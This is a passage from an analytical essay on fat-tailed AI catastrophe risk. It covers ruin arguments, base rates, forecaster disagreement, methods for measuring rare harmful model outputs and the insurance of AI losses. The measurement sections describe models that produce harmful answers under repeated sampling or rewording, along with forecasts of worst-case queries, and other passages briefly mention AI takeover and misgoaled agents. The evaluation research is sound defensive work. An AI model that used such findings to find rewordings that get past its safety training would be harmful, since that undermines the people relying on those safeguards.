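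Perrier's working example, called a fold, has a positive power. The new state grows as the square root of d, so a loss equal to the square of the state is proportional to d. The loss then has the same kind of tail as r, which is thin if r is normal and a power law if r has a power-law tail. If the loss grows as a higher power of d, its tail is fatter than that of r, but a normal r still does not produce a power law. Perrier recognizes this dependence on r and obtains the generalized Pareto curve of extreme value theory only when r has a suitable tail.

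He also concludes that limiting the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold. His equations show only that the chance of crossing is an upper limit on the chance of any loss, because a loss requires a crossing. The chance of exceeding a given loss falls towards zero as that loss grows, while the chance of crossing stays the same. The upper limit could still be useful if someone identified such a threshold in a real AI system, because keeping r well below it would prevent the large losses whatever their distribution.

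### Ruin and the precautionary principle

The argument from irreversibility holds even if harm does not follow a power law. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so later gains cannot offset it. If a society takes a 1% chance of ruin 100 times, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the same point in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* with a risk of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of survival falls to half after about 6,900 exposures. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

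The calculation assumes that every exposure carries an independent risk of the same size. If there is instead a 1% chance that a technology always causes ruin on first use, and a 99% chance that it never does, the chance of survival is 99% after either one use or 100. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each use as engineers learn, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%. AI developers might learn in this way, but each new model might also be more dangerous than the last, in which case the chance of survival would fall faster than in the calculation.

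Taleb and his co-authors also have an argument that doesn't depend on taking a risk repeatedly. Ruin is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The objection, much like Nordhaus's about the asteroid, is that this reasoning could rule out almost any action, since few have exactly zero chance of contributing to ruin. It also doesn't help us choose between two options that both carry such a risk. If advanced AI might cause extinction but might also prevent a pandemic that would cause it, building the AI and not building it both have infinite expected harm.

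Taleb and colleagues answer the first objection by limiting the principle to harm that is fat-tailed and can spread through the whole system. This leaves out risks like crossing a road, where one person's death doesn't cause others to die in the same way. They also think nature's ordinary variations have practically no chance of causing ruin, because the Earth has survived trillions of them. They exclude vaccines and small-scale nuclear energy, whose accidents stay local, but include genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. Even against a real threat of ruin, they prefer removing its source to adding a new intervention, which might bring its own risks. For AI, this would mean favouring holding back a dangerous system over building another to guard against it.

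*Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) calls the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and biologically naive. The principle's limits stop it from forbidding everything, but people can still disagree about which technologies can cause global ruin. For crops, that is a question for biologists, while for AI it depends on whether a failure could spread worldwide and become permanent. The ruin calculation assumes an answer to this question and can't be used to settle it.

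### Low probabilities and historical precedents

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in From the New World, argues that past pandemics and world wars do not make it unreasonable to give an even larger AI catastrophe a probability below 1% or 5%. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The piece argues that large systems often behave like this, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

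That is correct for independent coins, but the fat-tail argument is about harms that are not independent. If there is a 1% chance that someone has swapped all the coins for two-headed ones, the chance of all heads is about 1% whether there are 20 coins or 40. Anyone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance still needs a reason to suspect a similar common cause. A reader who replied to the essay suggested some, including an AI agent that learns the wrong goal and a person who deliberately builds a destructive system. The reader added up such scenarios to reach a low but non-zero total, so critics can dispute each one on its merits.

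The lack of a detailed scenario doesn't prove that the probability is tiny. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to say that AI smarter than humans is likely by 2030, partly because nobody can specify the operations that machines would use to build it. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026) answers that the same reasoning would dismiss any technology that hasn't been invented yet. He quotes Taleb's remark in *The Black Swan* that anyone who could prophesy the wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström's reply defeats a general reason for dismissing new technologies, but it doesn't show how probable this one is.

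Historical base rates are a better starting point than an assumed minimum. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Their frequency roughly follows a power law with α = 1, meaning that events ten times as severe are about a tenth as frequent. Steinhardt therefore estimates a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of the population, or about a 5% chance of one in 25 years.

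He does not extend the line to extinction. Doing so would give an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a species would have only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of surviving for 300,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. The power law must therefore stop holding somewhere before total extinction, at least for the dangers humanity has faced so far.

From the historical record, Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI. He reasons that AI shares several features with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, it may be able to coordinate in larger groups than people can, and it could cause political unrest by displacing workers. He also considers counterevidence, such as the absence of any comparable catastrophe from earlier technologies. His reasons are specific enough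 for others to examine, but two-thirds of his 15% total rests on his judgement about AI rather than on the historical record.

### Uncertainty about a probability

Forecasters disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but a wide spread of estimates is not the same as a fat tail of harm. The estimates are probabilities, which cannot exceed 100% however uncertain they are, while a fat tail concerns how bad the outcomes are.

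In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a forecaster with a background in health economics, studied the spread of estimates. He used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn, and asked 42 people for the probability of each. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together. About half the results were below 3%, because a single low answer makes the whole product small. About one in 20 was 50% or higher.

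Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results, while their simple average is around 15 to 19%. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the geometric mean is 2%. But the overall chance is about 20%, and a fair price for a bet would have to be based on that figure. His 1.6% is therefore not the overall probability of catastrophe that his survey implies.

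Bates grants that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and he doesn't want to overemphasize the figure. His more useful point is that an average doesn't show the spread. If the real risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be very useful, and a plan for a middling risk may suit neither case. He also warns that his method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. If the people or circumstances that make one step likely also make the others likely, the simple average would be higher than the one calculated from independent draws.

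Uncertainty about the size of a harm can create a fat tail. Weitzman gets a fat tail for climate change by averaging over many possible spreads of future consumption. For a single catastrophe of known size, the expected harm depends only on the average of the probability estimates, however widely they vary.

### Extinction as a limit

About 8 billion people are alive, so no catastrophe can kill more than that. For disasters short of extinction, the shape of the tail matters because it determines how much rarer a disaster that kills 10% of humanity is than one that kills 1%. The expected number of deaths from extinction among people alive today is its probability times 8 billion, which is 80 million at 1% and 800,000 at 0.01%. Researchers could estimate that probability by fitting a tail to smaller disasters if those came from the same process as extinction, as Cirillo and Taleb assume for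 war. Without such a fit for AI, the argument depends on a single disputed estimate of the probability of extinction.

Counting future generations raises the limit on harm. If 8 billion people were alive at any time, each for 80 years, 100 trillion would be born over the next million years. Extinction would then be more than 12,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of humanity but allowed it to recover. Taleb and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they say that harm grows without limit as destruction approaches 100%.

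The size of the loss now has its own tail, because it depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years adds 1,000 trillion expected lives, ten times the original figure. If the number of lives grows faster than the probability falls as futures get longer, the expected loss has no upper limit, which is another case of Nordhaus's strong tail dominance. Whether people who would never be born count as losses is an ethical question, and those who count them still need to estimate the probability of extinction.

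Some people who warn about AI consider catastrophe the likely outcome, not a tail risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports that the computer scientist David Krueger, who helped to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Their case depends on showing why AI would probably kill everyone, and a general argument that rare events matter does little to support or refute it. Someone who rejects their forecast may still think a 1% chance of extinction is far too high.

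### Catastrophe through smaller harms

A catastrophe can begin without a single extreme event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as misinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken institutions and trust. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread through society until it collapses permanently.

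In Kasirzadeh's account, the smaller harms add up, and each also reduces society's ability to absorb the next one. If they only added up, the account would resemble the thin-tailed case, in which a very bad total comes from many bad events together. Because they also weaken society, the final collapse may be extreme even if no single shock was. Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than 10, and each disruption permanently lowers that limit by 1. After six disruptions, a shock of 5 would destroy it, though it could have withstood that shock at the start.

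Anyone who looked only for the largest incidents could miss this process. Small incidents would help cause the catastrophe, so preventing them would reduce the risk, the opposite of the fire insurer's case. Kasirzadeh supports her account by analyzing how social systems depend on one another, but she doesn't estimate how likely such a collapse is. To test her account, researchers would need to find out whether societies recover between disruptions. If they do, the damage may never build up.

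## Measuring rare AI failures and pricing large losses

No record of AI catastrophes exists, but researchers can send a model the same request thousands of times and count its failures. Even very low failure rates matter when many people use a model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and users send a million queries a day, they will get an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%, and over a week it is 99.9%. But a safety test of 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful answers.

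### Repeated sampling

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models for this, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. For each request, they generated one answer without randomness and 10,000 with it, then used another model to judge which were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

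| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% if even one of 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model usually complied. Counting requests this way also makes the figures sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo-3-7B, because random false alarms at a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more than the 17.9% in the table. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could be a source of error.

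### Importance sampling

The rarer the failure, the more answers a tester needs. To estimate a probability to within about 10%, a tester has to see around 100 failures, which takes about a million answers if the probability is 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reweights them to correct for the alteration:

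estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered version with probability q(xᵢ). Suppose half of the altered version's answers are harmful, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those harmful answers. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore 250/5,000 divided by 500, or about 1 in 10,000.

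The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered version rarely gives a harmful answer that is common in the original, most samples will miss that answer, and it will carry an enormous weight in the few that include it. Most estimates will then be too low, for the same reason that the average of a sample from a fat-tailed distribution is usually too low.

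In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 answers. They checked the method against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion they report for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models.

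An accurate estimate of how often a model answers a request harmfully may not apply when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. To predict what will happen in real use, testers therefore need to know how the probability varies across queries.

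### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this with extreme value theory, which Cirillo and Taleb applied to wars. For each test query they measure p, the probability that the model's answer will show an unwanted behaviour. p is informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

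Suppose 1 query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, the exponent keeps halving each time queries become ten times as rare, so 1 query in 10,000 should have a p above 10⁻², and 1 in 100,000 should have a p above 10⁻¹. A developer whose worst query out of 1,000 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure should therefore expect the worst query out of 100,000 to have about a 10% chance.

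Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison that included tests of only 100 queries, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

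Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how such forecasts can fail. A straight line on the plot means that the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. If the share falls more slowly than that, the worst queries will be worse than the forecast. The forecast will also be too low if the test contains none of the most dangerous kind of query. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. On toxic prompts from real users, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

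A better forecasting method won't help if common queries carry no information about a rare kind of query, so researchers changed the models instead. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier, they left out the parts of each update that raised a query's risk score.

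In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. On a simulated grid with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as from training the agent to perform better. Worst-case risk fell in both settings. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model achieved a factor of 3.2. However, Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the kinds of query they included in training. Their method can help with a rare danger that developers already know about, but not with one that would be a Black Swan for them.

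Forecasts of this kind also depend on how closely deployment resembles the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which may not hold if attackers adapt to a model's weaknesses or users find new uses for it. They checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but people send language models billions of queries a day.

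### Frequency and damage

All these methods estimate how often a model fails, but none measures how much damage a failure does. Suppose a model fails once a day and nearly every failure costs $100, but one in a million costs $1 trillion. The average failure costs about $1 million, almost entirely because of an event that happens about once in 2,700 years. A tester who knows the exact failure rate but has seen only $100 failures could underestimate the expected damage by a factor of 10,000.

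Insurers need to know both how often losses occur and how large they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the two are moving in opposite directions. Each year from 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents doubled while an index of AI usage grew 4.5-fold. Over the two years, the number of incidents therefore roughly quadrupled, but incidents per use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions, and the incident index combines very different kinds of incident.

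The largest losses appear to be growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements from its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues also point to a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

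The largest loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the tail stays the same. Under a power law with α = 1, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about four times as large. The increase from one customer's refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater than that, but nobody could estimate a tail exponent from these few prominent cases.

### The limits of private insurance

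A defect in one model could also lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A sufficiently fat tail also prevents insurers from spreading the risk by selling more policies. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. For comparison, they estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the US about $150 billion and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

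For losses beyond that limit, they suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a mutual company, as nuclear plant operators do. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and governments could cover the largest losses. None of these arrangements could insure against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

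Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their existing policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a US market for AI insurance.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

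Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But Anthropic has already had a much smaller loss that its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

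Insurers usually set prices from past claims, which is impossible for a disaster without precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, would then estimate how often each disaster would happen and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat this with new scenarios and update the total estimated loss.

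The idea comes from the US government's terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

The simplest version of the model adds up the losses Z from however many events N(t) have occurred by time t:

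X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If one kind of event happens λ times a year on average, and each event costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The total expected loss is the sum across the different kinds of event. The table shows an example with invented scenarios and figures.

| Invented scenario | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty AI update halts payments | 0.1 | $400 million | $40 million |
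| An AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a regional power grid | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack disables infrastructure nationwide | 0.001 | $200 billion | $200 million |

The expected loss is $340 million a year, and more than half of it comes from an event that happens about once in 1,000 years. About 89% of years would have none of these events, so an insurer relying on a short record might see no risk. The insurer would also need far more than $340 million in reserve, since the ES for the worst 1% of years is about $25 billion. If the underwriters tripled their estimate for the rarest event, which no existing data could rule out, the expected loss would rise to $740 million.

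Carpenter and colleagues assume that each kind of loss has a finite mean, and some of their results also require a finite variance. Their method therefore doesn't cover the fattest tails unless the loss has an upper limit. They also assume that events are independent, although they acknowledge that one successful attack could lead to others.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government should run the terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. Critics could object that the resulting prices would rest on judgement. Carpenter and colleagues concede that underwriters would have no real losses to check their estimates against, and that the writers might favour scenarios that are dramatic or resemble past events. They reply that keeping the writers and underwriters separate lets underwriters give a frightening story a very low probability if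 they doubt it. They also argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios.

Separation would help if the writers exaggerated, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that both groups shared. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which a critic would doubt. It also calculates the error of an analyst who ignores the scenarios by comparing the analyst's estimate with the estimate of those who use them. This shows that the analyst's estimate is lower, but not that it is less accurate.

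Insurers that refuse to estimate a risk still have to judge whether to exclude it or cover it without charging for it. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is in policies that were not priced for it.

Some of the estimates also need less judgement than others. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate the size of their losses. They can work out much of this from their own records, because they know which buildings they insure near the imaginary bomb. For AI, an insurer could count the customers who depend on the same model and estimate what it would owe them if the model failed for a week. It could then limit how much of this cover it sells, even if nobody agreed on the probability of such a failure.
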